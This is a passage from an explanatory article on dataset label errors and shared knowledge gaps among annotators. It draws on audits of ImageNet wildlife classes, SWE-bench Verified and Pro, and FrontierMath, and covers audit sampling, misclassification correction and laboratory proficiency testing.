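When specialists and non-specialists disagree, the specialists may know more, or they may just have different tastes. In the writing study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the odds ratios imply that trained readers preferred the model's passages for quality about 27% of the time when the model had only received instructions, while general readers preferred them about 57% of the time. The trained readers may have recognised faults that the general readers missed. But they and the writers of the competing passages had studied in similar programmes, so they may also have shared a taste. However, the trained readers preferred the fine-tuned model 58% of the time, so they were not simply loyal to their peers.

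*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that groups of mostly lay readers favoured complex sentences and readability, while critics and professional writers gave more weight to themes, expressive style and coherence. Much of this difference is preference rather than error, but some literary judgments depend on knowledge. For example, people can recognise a cliché only if they have seen it before.

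Non-specialists are sometimes better judges than experts. In some questions, Kumar and colleagues asked crowd workers and experts how understood or accepted a reply would make someone feel. The recipients of the replies had rated this themselves. On six of these questions, the crowd workers agreed more closely with the recipients (a median kappa of 0.33) than the experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowd workers may both have been inclined to rate generously. Still, a project that wanted to know how a reply felt would have had little reason to prefer the experts' labels.

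In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, young people rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant and useful than those of health professionals. Professionals who rated the answers found no significant difference. Young people can say which advice they find useful, but they may not know whether it is safe.

Asking evaluators about facts and preferences separately makes the two easier to tell apart. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared answers from physicians and ChatGPT to questions about drug treatment. All three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. Their agreement was 0.94 on which answers they preferred, but 0.49 on which contained factual errors.

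| Evaluator | Physicians' answers judged to contain errors | ChatGPT's answers judged to contain errors |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6% | 46% |
| Advanced | 7% | 33% |
| Expert | 17% | 56% |

The evaluators agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better, so a lead who asked only that question would not have learned that they reported different numbers of errors. The expert reported the most errors, which suggests better knowledge, although the beginner reported more errors in ChatGPT's answers than the advanced evaluator did. There was only one evaluator at each level, so some of the differences may be due to the individuals rather than their expertise.

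Another approach is to make raters point to each error. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators do this, and usually deducted five points for a major error, one for most minor errors, and none for purely subjective objections. Ranking the translations by major errors alone gave almost the same order as the full scores. The professionals therefore marked the machine translations down mainly for definite mistakes, most of them mistranslations, which another translator could check against the original. Identifying such mistakes is much better evidence of superior knowledge than giving a lower overall rating.

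Researchers can also remove most of the doubt by fixing the right answer beforehand. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people read medical advice from a chatbot without being told which advice was accurate. Between 62% and 87% recognised each accurate piece as accurate. One piece of advice about chest pain was inaccurate, and 27% thought it was accurate, 31% were neutral and 42% disagreed. The 27% were mistaken, because the accuracy of the advice was not a matter of preference. But the group did not share a ceiling on this item, because many members rejected the advice. If a project had picked three of these people at random, there would have been only about a 2% chance that all three accepted it.

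When an annotator and an expert interpret a meme differently, nobody can fix the right answer beforehand, but the expert can explain the label and ask the annotators to look again. If they understand the definition and still disagree, the disagreement is more likely about interpretation. If they change their minds, they may only be deferring to the expert, so it would be better to show them the explanation without the expert's name, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did with explanations written by annotators.

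## Audits of finished datasets

The meme project had an expert on hand every week. Most datasets get no such check before release, but specialists sometimes audit the labels afterwards. An audit can show how many errors the original review missed, but it rarely shows why. A missed error is evidence of a shared ceiling only if the reviewers looked at the item and could not have known the right answer.

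### Wild animals in ImageNet

ImageNet-1k is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and compare image-recognition models. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) audited its 269 wild animal classes, which contain 27% of the images. For the audit, 20 specialists, each with at least a graduate-level education in the animals they checked, examined all 13,450 wildlife images in the validation set, which researchers use to score models.

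The people who first labelled these images had no such training. ImageNet's candidate photographs came from Google Image Search, and members of the general public working on Amazon's Mechanical Turk decided whether to accept them, with no wildlife experts involved.

The specialists found wrong labels on 12.3% of the images, or about 1,650. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, which made up 13% of the images but nearly 30% of the errors. Five classes had error rates of at least 90%, and the ten worst classes together contained a quarter of all the errors. The mislabeled images within a class often showed the same kind of animal.

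| Class | Wrong images | What most of the wrong images show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 96% or 98% | Domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the European species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets |

The black-footed ferret is an endangered, nocturnal animal that few people see, while domestic ferrets are common pets. Luccioni and Rolnick think the image search returned mostly pets and the workers accepted them. They report 2 correct photographs out of 50 in their text, an error rate of 96%, but their table lists 98%, which would mean only 1 was correct. The difference does not affect the argument.

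Names as well as appearances misled workers. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means a young fox of any species, so a worker who knew the word but had never heard of the species could reasonably have accepted a photograph of a fox cub. Leaf beetles are a family of beetles, and many of the wrong images in that class show ladybugs, which don't belong to the family and have their own class in ImageNet. The workers presumably recognised the ladybugs but probably didn't know that "leaf beetle" means something narrower than a beetle on a leaf. Whoever wrote the guidelines could have explained this in a sentence, if they knew it themselves.

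### Whether the ImageNet workers lacked knowledge

The errors largely fit a shared knowledge ceiling. Error rates were below 5% in 65% of the bird classes but above 25% in 40% of the reptile classes, whereas random slips alone would have led to similar rates across classes. Classes that name a single species had an error rate of 15.5%, compared with 9.2% for broader classes such as "scorpion". People who can recognise a frog but not a tailed frog would produce a difference like this.

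Workers who accepted every photograph without looking would produce the same pattern. The error rate of each class would then depend entirely on the search results, and a search for a rare species probably returns more wrong photographs than a search for scorpions.

The low error rates in many bird classes count against this explanation. An unfiltered image search would probably return more than 5% unsuitable pictures, so the workers must have rejected some. The workers' individual votes would be more direct evidence, since a worker who rejected a picture of a ferret cage and accepted one of a pet ferret was clearly paying attention. Luccioni and Rolnick compared the specialists' answers only with the finished labels, so their audit doesn't show how often the workers were unanimous.

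At least one error does look careless. Among the supposed birds, the specialists found a ground squirrel, which people can tell from a bird without any training in zoology. They also found a hawkmoth, but that mistake is easier to make because some hawkmoths hover at flowers and look very much like hummingbirds.

The workers could have looked up the black-footed ferret, but people seldom look up an animal they think they recognise. The name would not have warned them, because many pet ferrets also have dark feet. A worker who doesn't know that there are two species has no reason to check which one is in the picture. In practice, that is enough to create a shared ceiling, though a single photograph of the right species might have removed it.

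Other errors come from the classes themselves. The specialists judged 11.5% of the wildlife classes unclear and found that 11.9% overlapped with another class. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for meerkats and mongooses, although a meerkat is a type of mongoose. It also has classes for "African elephant" and "tusker", and most tuskers are African elephants. An insect specialist explained that "cricket" can refer to one family or to a much larger group that includes katydids, so calling a katydid a cricket "isn't necessarily incorrect". More knowledge would not have helped the workers choose between two labels that both fit.

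The specialists' answers seem fairly reliable. Two or three people independently reviewed each of seven sets of classes, and one person reviewed the eighth. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.72. The majority answer decided each question, and Luccioni and Rolnick counted a tie in favour of the existing label, so the 12.3% is more likely to be slightly too low than too high. For the birds, an earlier study by other researchers suggested an error rate of at least 4%, which is consistent with the 7% in this audit.

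Two specialists could name the exact species in only 86.8% of the bird photographs. The other photographs either didn't show the features that distinguish the species or showed birds that nobody can identify to species level from an image alone, so choosing different annotators would not remove this limit.

The wildlife errors amount to about 3.3% of ImageNet's whole validation set, which could matter when comparing leading models because their scores often differ by very small margins. The validation images are meant to represent the full dataset, so the training images probably contain similar errors, which models can learn and repeat.

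### SWE-bench Verified

Specialists found errors in ImageNet that its workers had missed, which is not very surprising because the workers were not specialists. Software benchmarks provide a harder test because experienced programmers had already reviewed some of the problems.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. An AI model reads a description of each problem and changes the code to fix it. Automated tests that the model can't see then determine whether the fix counts as correct. These tests serve the same purpose as labels in other datasets, so a faulty test is equivalent to a wrong label.

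The projects' programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so some tests reject other fixes that work just as well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the affected problems from the benchmark. OpenAI hired 93 software developers experienced in Python and had three of them review each of 1,699 problems. The developers rated, from 0 to 3, how incomplete each problem's description was and how far its tests would reject valid solutions. They were not necessarily experts in the software concerned, but they had time to familiarise themselves with it. To qualify, they had to pass a trial based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had already rated, much like the gold items in an annotation project.

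OpenAI discarded a problem if even one of the three developers rated it 2 or 3 or reported another major fault. This rule eliminated 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for the new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

The review seems to have helped. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original problems and 33.2% of the verified ones. The success rate also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from discarding the hardest ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later estimated that between 5% and 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. The three-person review was the more important of its two main reasons for confidence.

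One objection was enough to remove a problem, so any serious flaw left in the 500 problems had gotten past all three developers.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

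| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI reports percentages, and the numbers of problems are calculated from them. It says that at least 59.4% of the problems it audited are flawed. That figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model often failed, and an unfair test is one reason for failing. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, 82 flawed problems out of 500 is 16.4%, well above Epoch's range.

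Some of those 362 may be flawed too. A model can pass an unfair test if its training data included the original solution. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter with a specific name that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the software's history.

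### What the first developers could have noticed

The engineers of 2026 had no obvious knowledge that the developers of 2024 lacked. In one flawed problem, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail. Any Python developer who compared the tests with the description could have spotted this. OpenAI had explained the need for the review with a very similar example, a test that required the exact wording of a warning that the description never mentioned.

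Another flawed problem might have required more specialised knowledge to spot. It concerns a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, that solves equations in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). The programmers' original fix dealt with three faults in this function, but the benchmark's description covers only one. A reviewer who knew little number theory could easily have missed that some of the tests checked something else.

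The later engineers may also have benefited from knowing where to look, because a problem that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve was an obvious one to check. OpenAI also had attempts in which models made the fix that the description asked for but failed the tests. Reviewers in 2024 had to imagine a correct solution that the tests would reject, which takes more effort than examining one.

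Ordinary oversight could explain the numbers without any shared ceiling. In 2024 the developers rejected about 1,160 problems. If all of these were flawed, and the 82 were the only flawed problems they let through, they missed 82 out of about 1,240, or 6.6%. Three people who each independently overlooked 40% of the flawed problems would all miss the same one about 6.4% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. OpenAI admitted that its rule probably removed some sound problems. If half of the rejections were false alarms, each developer would have had to overlook about 50% of the flawed problems.

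Those rates are high but plausible, given that reviewers for the *BMJ* missed about 70% of the major errors that researchers had planted in papers. A complete audit of SWE-bench Verified would probably find more than 82 flawed problems, which would raise the rates somewhat. The calculation shows that a count of surviving errors can't establish that the developers shared a blind spot, though it doesn't prove that they overlooked the flaws independently.

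The developers may also have noticed some of the flaws but considered them minor. Problems with a rating of 1 stayed in the benchmark. OpenAI published all the ratings from 2024, and its examples include the developers' written reasons, so anyone could check how the three reviewers judged the `get_annotation` problem. If one of them mentioned the function's name and gave a rating of 1, the flaw remained because of a lenient judgment. If all three wrote that the tests allowed every reasonable solution, they missed the flaw, though a reader would still have to decide whether they could have recognized it.

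### SWE-bench Pro

After its audit, OpenAI recommended that researchers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that Scale AI released the benchmark and that its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

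The 30% is OpenAI's own estimate. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, someone who had separately audited the complete set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. According to this account, some of the tests require a name exactly as the original programmer wrote it. The two estimates may both be right, because a broken task can still be solvable.

The best models' scores suggest that many broken tasks were solvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that these scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. Some broken tests may have been too easy to pass, or the models may have guessed or remembered the details that the tests required.

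According to OpenAI, the main fault was again that the tests were too strict, because programmers had written them to verify one specific change. OpenAI had described the same fault in the post that recommended the benchmark, so missing knowledge can't explain the recommendation. The reasons it gave concerned contamination, meaning that models had already seen the solutions in training, and it had found less of that in SWE-bench Pro. It apparently had not yet examined the new tests as closely as the old ones. That explains the recommendation, but not how the faults got past whoever prepared the tasks. Explaining that would require knowing who had checked the tests before release and what they had looked for.

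### FrontierMath

Specialists seem more likely to share a ceiling in mathematics, because very few people may be able to check a given problem. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult, unpublished problems that Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians to test AI models (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem to verify its answer, look for ambiguities and assess its difficulty. Epoch also arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

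Later checks found far more errors. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports faults in two problems that came to light while Epoch was testing OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 Pro should have received credit for solving both. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

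The 42% applies to the whole collection, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. It is also about eight times the rate that the second reviewers found. The collection grew after 2024, so the two rates don't cover exactly the same problems. If they did, the second reviewers would have detected only about one error in eight. They examined a random sample, so an unrepresentative choice of problems is unlikely to explain the difference. Random sampling doesn't help a second reviewer notice errors that the first one missed.

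The reviewers may have lacked the necessary knowledge. Modern mathematics is so specialised that even outstanding mathematicians can't judge much of it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, said that the problems he had looked at were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. A reviewer from a neighbouring field might follow the general argument of a solution but be unable to tell whether each step was right.

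Lack of time seems at least as likely, though. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", which fits a wrong sign or a forgotten special case better than a misunderstanding of the subject. Mathematicians know to look for such mistakes, but finding them may require reworking the entire solution, which can take days. A reviewer with only a few hours would probably have had to accept some calculations without checking them. Epoch could correct 135 problems and had to remove only 12, which also suggests that the right answers were within reach, although the AI-assisted review may have supplied some of them.

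Epoch's updates don't break the errors down by cause, so the question remains open. It would help to know how long each reviewer spent on a problem, whether they recalculated the answer, and how close the problem was to their research.

After the corrections, every model scored higher, while the rankings stayed similar. The models had evidently been losing marks for correct answers, so they did not share the mistakes in the answer key. Correcting ImageNet's validation labels might instead lower scores on the black-footed ferret class, because models may have learned from the training images that pet ferrets belong to it.

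### Telling a shared ceiling from carelessness

The test outlined for the wasp photographs, which compares the annotators' second look with specialists' answers, would also suit these datasets. But the original reviewers may be impossible to trace years later. A project could instead recruit new people with the same background and warn them that some items are wrong. The batch should also include correct items, so that nobody can succeed by objecting to everything.

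For the `get_annotation` problem, such a test would take a few Python developers and perhaps an hour. For the ferrets, the recruits would be members of the public without a field guide.

The original records can help explain errors even when nobody repeats the work. Votes show whether the reviewers agreed, and timings can reveal people who clicked through without looking. Written reasons are usually better evidence than either. A worker who wrote "ferret with black feet" beside a photograph of a pet had looked at it but had not known about the other species. If the worker had written only "yes", the error could have come from not looking or from not knowing.

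On the evidence available, the errors sort roughly as follows.

| Errors | Most likely explanation | What could settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Pet ferrets accepted as black-footed ferrets | Missing knowledge | The workers' votes, or a new test with members of the public |
| Ladybugs accepted as leaf beetles | Missing knowledge of what the name means | The instructions that the workers received |
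| A ground squirrel among the birds | Haste | A second look by almost anyone |
| Elephants that fit two classes | Ambiguity | Clearer classes |
| Software tests that require an unmentioned function name | Haste, or a lenient judgment | The ratings and reasons from 2024 |
| Software tests for faults that the description leaves out | Unclear | A new review by developers with and without knowledge of the software |
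| Faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro | Unclear | Records of any review before release |
| Errors in FrontierMath | Unclear, perhaps mostly haste | The reviewers' notes, time and specialities |

A dataset's error rate is a poor guide to what caused the errors. FrontierMath's error rate was more than three times that of the ImageNet wildlife images, but ImageNet is much stronger evidence of a shared ceiling, because its auditors knew things about animals that the original workers almost certainly did not.

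The audits of specialists' work were less likely to reveal a ceiling. The software engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified had much the same training as the developers who first reviewed it. They could find what those developers had overlooked, but they would have been just as likely to miss problems that required knowledge neither group had.

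## Checks that bring knowledge from outside the team

Usually, only someone who knows more than a team's members can tell whether the team lacked knowledge. That person's time is often scarce, so the project lead has to choose which labels to send them. Leads usually send the items on which annotators disagreed, but this misses most of the errors that only an outsider could find.

### Why an audit has to include unanimous items

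In the wasp project, the three annotators disagreed about roughly 67 of the 1,000 photographs and gave the same label to the rest. An entomologist could check either set of photographs.

| | Photographs | Wrong majority labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators split two to one | 67 | 15 | 22% |
| Annotators unanimous | 933 | 86 | 9% |

The usual rule makes sense because disputed photographs are more than twice as likely as the others to have a wrong label, so an hour spent checking them corrects more labels. But an entomologist who checked only those photographs would leave 86 wrong labels in the dataset.

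She might do better by treating the disputed photographs as clues. About 14 of them show hornet moths or velvet ants, and once she had seen a few velvet ants labelled as "other insects", she could ask for every similar photograph. This works only because the annotators were occasionally right by luck. If they had mislabelled every velvet ant, they would never have disagreed about one.

Medical researchers know this problem from discrepancy analysis, in which they compare a new test with an existing, imperfect one and use a third test only on specimens where the two differ. A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), reports that experts typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased.

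If the existing test initially serves as the truth, every disagreement counts as an error by the new test. The third test can show that some of these weren't errors, but it can't reveal any others because nobody rechecks the specimens on which the first two tests agreed. This biases the comparison in favor of the new test, because its apparent accuracy can only go up.

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) describes a more careful use of a third test. The new panel and the existing test disagreed on 86 results, and the third test matched the new panel on 55 and the existing test on 31. The researchers reported these figures but didn't reclassify any results, because they had used the third test only on disputed specimens and it could also be wrong.

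### How many labels to check

If 10% of a dataset's unanimous items are wrong and an auditor picks $n$ unanimous items at random, the probability that all $n$ are right is $0.9^n$. For 29 items that is 4.7%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

One error is enough to show that the annotators can be unanimous and wrong, but 29 items give only a rough idea of how often this happens. To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $d$ with 95% confidence, the standard approximation is

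$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

With an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, $n$ is about 385. The formula assumes a large dataset. For the 933 unanimous wasp photographs, a sample of about 273 would be enough, because it would be a large share of the set.

The auditor may also find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 100 items without an error, the lead can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, and after 300 that it is below 1%. But 29 items without an error are compatible with a rate of nearly 10%.

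In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) warn that simple approximations can be unreliable when errors are rare, and recommend exact confidence intervals. For leads who only need to know whether a batch is good enough, they also adapt acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. In the version that takes the least work, a reviewer checks one item at a time and stops once the evidence is clear.

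Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL-2003, a dataset of sentences in which annotators had marked names. About 6.4% of the 3,380 sentences contained an error. Under a strict standard that treats a 1% error rate as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable, the reviewer needed to check about 92 sentences on average and nearly always rejected the data. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 803 sentences. The method saves less checking when the error rate lies between the two limits. For a set of film reviews with about 2% errors, it took about 460 checks on average, and the reviewer accepted the data in some simulations and rejected it in others.

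All these calculations concern the overall error rate. A random sample can miss a misconception that affects only a few items. In ImageNet, for example, nearly all the photographs labelled as black-footed ferrets were mislabelled, but the class contained only 50 of the 13,450 wildlife images in the validation set. A random sample of 385 images would have had a 24% chance of including none of those 50. Checking two random images from each of the 269 classes would have taken 538 checks and almost certainly exposed the problem. If the classes had differed in size, the auditor would have had to weight each class by its size to estimate the overall error rate.

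The same applies to the wasp project, where the annotators share two misconceptions. A sample of 29 unanimous photographs has a 94% chance of including at least one error, but roughly a one in four chance of including no mislabelled velvet ant. The entomologist would need to check 64 for a 95% chance of finding a mislabelled velvet ant. A lead who has corrected the hornet moth labels shouldn't assume that the team had only that gap.

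### Correcting for an auditor's mistakes

So far the auditor has always been right. In practice, an auditor will accept some wrong labels and reject some right ones. If $m$ is the share of wrong labels that the auditor misses, and $f$ is the share of right labels that the auditor rejects by mistake (false alarms), then

$$\text{observed error rate} = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

where $p$ is the true error rate. Solving for $p$ gives

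$$p = \frac{\text{observed error rate} - f}{1 - f - m}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and where it can go wrong.

Suppose an auditor rejects 7.1% of the labels in a sample, misses 29% of wrong labels and never rejects a right one. The corrected error rate is 0.071 / 0.71, or 10%. False alarms can change this estimate considerably, because most labels are right and the auditor has many chances to reject one by mistake. If the auditor wrongly rejected 2% of the right labels, the corrected rate would be 7.4%.

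The lead also needs good estimates of $m$ and $f$. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had compared the same test with a more reliable one, and correcting for the error rates from that comparison reduced the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could have been close to zero or several times higher. Most of this uncertainty came from the false-alarm rate, which the earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

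A lead could easily overlook the uncertainty in a test's error rates. Three of the four traditional confidence intervals in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020) treat those rates as known exactly. The fourth allows for the uncertainty but performs poorly for other reasons.

An auditor with the same knowledge ceiling as the annotators causes a worse problem. The correction works only if the auditor's error rates are the same on the test items and the audited items. Suppose that a dataset of 1,000 labels contains 20 slips and 80 errors that nobody in the pool can recognise. The lead tests an auditor from the same pool on errors that the pool can recognise, and the auditor misses 29% of them. In the real dataset, the auditor finds 14 of the slips and none of the other 80 errors.

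The observed error rate is then 1.4%, and the correction raises it to 2%, but the true rate is 10%. The formula accounts for the slips she overlooked, but not for errors she could never have recognised. To calculate the true rate, the lead would need to know that she misses about 86% of this dataset's errors. Measuring that would require someone who could recognise the 80 errors she can't, and it would be simpler to make that person the auditor.

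The formula fails if every error in the audit is beyond the auditor's knowledge. She is then as likely to reject a right label as a wrong one, so the denominator is zero and her verdicts contain no information about the true error rate.

### Comparing the outside checks

Besides auditing annotations afterward, a team can bring in outside knowledge through checks that start earlier or don't rely on a specialist's opinion.

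| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items written outside the pool | Someone with further knowledge, before or during annotation | Gaps in knowledge that the items happen to test | Gaps that the author shares or didn't think to test |
| Planted errors | Labels known to be wrong, ideally supplied by an outsider | Careless reviewers, and missing knowledge if an outsider chose the errors | Real errors unlike the planted ones |
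| A second pool with different training | People who learned the subject in another way | Items on which the two pools' beliefs differ | Mistakes that both pools make |
| Running code or checking a formal proof | A claim precise enough for a computer to test | Wrong results and invalid steps | Untested cases, or a statement that doesn't express the intended claim |
| Waiting for an outcome | A later event that settles the question | Wrong predictions and diagnoses, even unanimous ones | Errors whose consequences never become known |

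Gold items often require the least expert time of these checks, since the entomologist can label a set once and the lead can use it for every new annotator. But projects normally use them to grade individual annotators. A lead who sees all three annotators fail the same gold item may assume that the gold answer is wrong and delete the item.

Discarding the gold items that everyone fails would throw away the most useful result. The wasp annotators would all mislabel an ordinary photograph by accident about eight times in a million, but they would all be wrong about a velvet ant 86% of the time. When everyone fails a gold item, either the pool lacks knowledge or the item is faulty, and the lead needs to find out which.

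The entomologist may also fail to test for a misconception that would never occur to her, such as mistaking a moth for a hornet. Drawing the gold items at random from the project's own photographs solves this, because the selection doesn't depend on what she thinks beginners find difficult.

Planted errors test reviewers rather than annotators. The lead changes some correct labels to wrong ones and counts how many the reviewers find. The *BMJ* tested its peer reviewers in a similar way. A lead with the same knowledge as the team can measure how careful the reviewers are, but can plant only errors the team can recognise.

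An outsider could add new photographs of velvet ants labeled "other insects". If the reviewers found nearly all of the lead's errors but none of the outsider's, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

A second pool can help without knowing more than the original one overall. Three moth collectors, for example, would recognise the hornet moths but might know nothing about velvet ants. Comparing their labels with the original ones would reveal about half of the shared errors. The comparison wouldn't show which pool was right, so someone would still have to look into each conflict. An AI model might also serve as a second pool if it makes different mistakes from the annotators.

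A computer can check some labels without relying on what the team believes. Suppose annotators are checking the statement that `round(2.5)` returns 3 in Python. They all learned at school to round halves up, so they all mark it as correct. Running the code takes a second and returns 2, because Python rounds halves to the nearest even number.

But running a program checks only the cases that somebody tries. The formula $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime number for every whole number from 0 to 39, so a team that tested the first 40 values could agree that it always does. It fails at 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. The tests can also be wrong, because people write them. The SWE-bench audits found tests that rejected correct solutions.

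A formal proof can cover every case at once. Someone writes the claim and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules. This catches an invalid step even if every mathematician who read the proof accepted it. However, the program can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so a careless translation into Lean can make a claim provable in cases where the original has no meaning. Checking the translation requires someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language.

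For forecasts and many medical labels, the correct answer becomes known later. Doctors who read mammograms can compare their readings with later diagnoses and with biopsies, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample. Biopsies alone would have the same weakness as reviewing only disagreements, because women whose mammograms look clear don't normally have a biopsy.

Suppose two readers agree that 9,500 of 10,000 mammograms show no cancer, and 12 of the women whose mammograms they cleared learn within a year that they have breast cancer. Comparing the two readers' answers could not have identified any of these 12 cases. Other specialists could then check the old images for signs that both readers missed.

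Even so, the outcome is an imperfect answer key. Some of the 12 tumours may have been invisible at the time or have developed since, so the readers may have made fewer than 12 mistakes. A slow-growing cancer may not be found within the year, which would hide a real mistake. The pathologist can also misread a biopsy. And a team that needs its labels next month can't wait a year.

### Proficiency testing in medical laboratories

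Medical laboratories have used outside checks for more than 70 years. In proficiency testing, also called external quality assessment, an organiser sends samples of the same material to many laboratories, which measure them without knowing the right result. The organiser then compares each laboratory's result with a target.

*Proficiency Testing/External Quality Assessment* (Miller, Jones and colleagues, 2011) describes two main ways to set that target. One is to average the results of a peer group, usually laboratories that use the same manufacturer's equipment and chemicals. The other is to measure the sample with a reference method, a more exact procedure that is usually too expensive for routine use.

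Comparing laboratories with their peers works much like measuring agreement between annotators. It can identify a laboratory that operates its equipment incorrectly, but Miller and colleagues warn that it may miss a manufacturer's error that affects every laboratory in a region. For example, if the manufacturer supplies them all with faulty calibrators, the materials used to set up their instruments, their results and the average of those results shift together.

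Researchers still often have to rely on peer averages. *Longitudinal Sigma-Metric Profiling of Two Clinical Chemistry Platforms* (2026) used them to judge two types of laboratory equipment, and acknowledged that they would not reveal a bias shared by every laboratory using the same method.

A reference method can reveal an error that laboratories share. Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) examined a German testing scheme for testosterone in *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment*. They found that in October 2020, laboratories using one manufacturer's test reported results about 24% below the reference value on average. For a sample containing 20 units of testosterone, a typical laboratory in that group would have reported about 15. Its peers would have reported about the same, so a comparison with their average would have shown almost no error.

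A year later, the group's average was less than 14% below the reference value, probably because the manufacturer had modified its test.

Even with a reference value, someone has to look at the whole group's results. The scheme allows each laboratory to differ from the reference by up to 35%, so a laboratory that was 24% too low would have passed. The shared bias becomes obvious only when the organiser averages the laboratories' deviations. A lead with gold items from outside the pool should likewise check whether annotators make the same mistakes, even if each person scores above the pass mark.

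### When the test sample is misleading

Even with a reference method, a check can miss errors if the test samples don't behave like samples from patients. Organisers often process blood serum to make it last longer or to reach a particular concentration, and this can affect some tests. In the same study by Vierbaum and colleagues, another manufacturer's testosterone test was only 3.6% too low on processed samples but 28.4% too low on fresh serum, so a scheme that used only processed samples would have missed a serious bias.

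Processing a sample can also create differences between laboratories' results that don't exist for patient samples. In an example from Miller and colleagues, four groups of laboratories measured vitamin D in a processed sample and in fresh-frozen serum. The groups' averages ranged from 51 to 120 nanograms per millilitre for the processed sample, but only from 24 to 30 for the fresh-frozen serum.

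Gold items can have both problems. A sharp museum photograph of a velvet ant may show details invisible in a blurred picture from someone's garden, so annotators could pass the gold item and still mislabel most of the photographs in the dataset. Gold items should therefore come from the same source as the rest of the data.

Sometimes the item is faulty. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* (Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) describes one batch of samples for measuring creatinine, which doctors use to assess kidney function. With one type of method, every manufacturer's group gave results far from the reference value. The organisers concluded that the material was faulty and discarded the batch.

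If they had looked only at how many laboratories failed, they might have concluded that all the manufacturers shared a serious bias. When every annotator fails a gold item, the project lead must likewise decide whether the annotators lack knowledge or the item is faulty. The lead can ask the item's author to explain the answer, and then try other photographs of the same species. If the annotators fail those too, missing knowledge is much more likely than a faulty item.

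### When peers are right, or there is no reference

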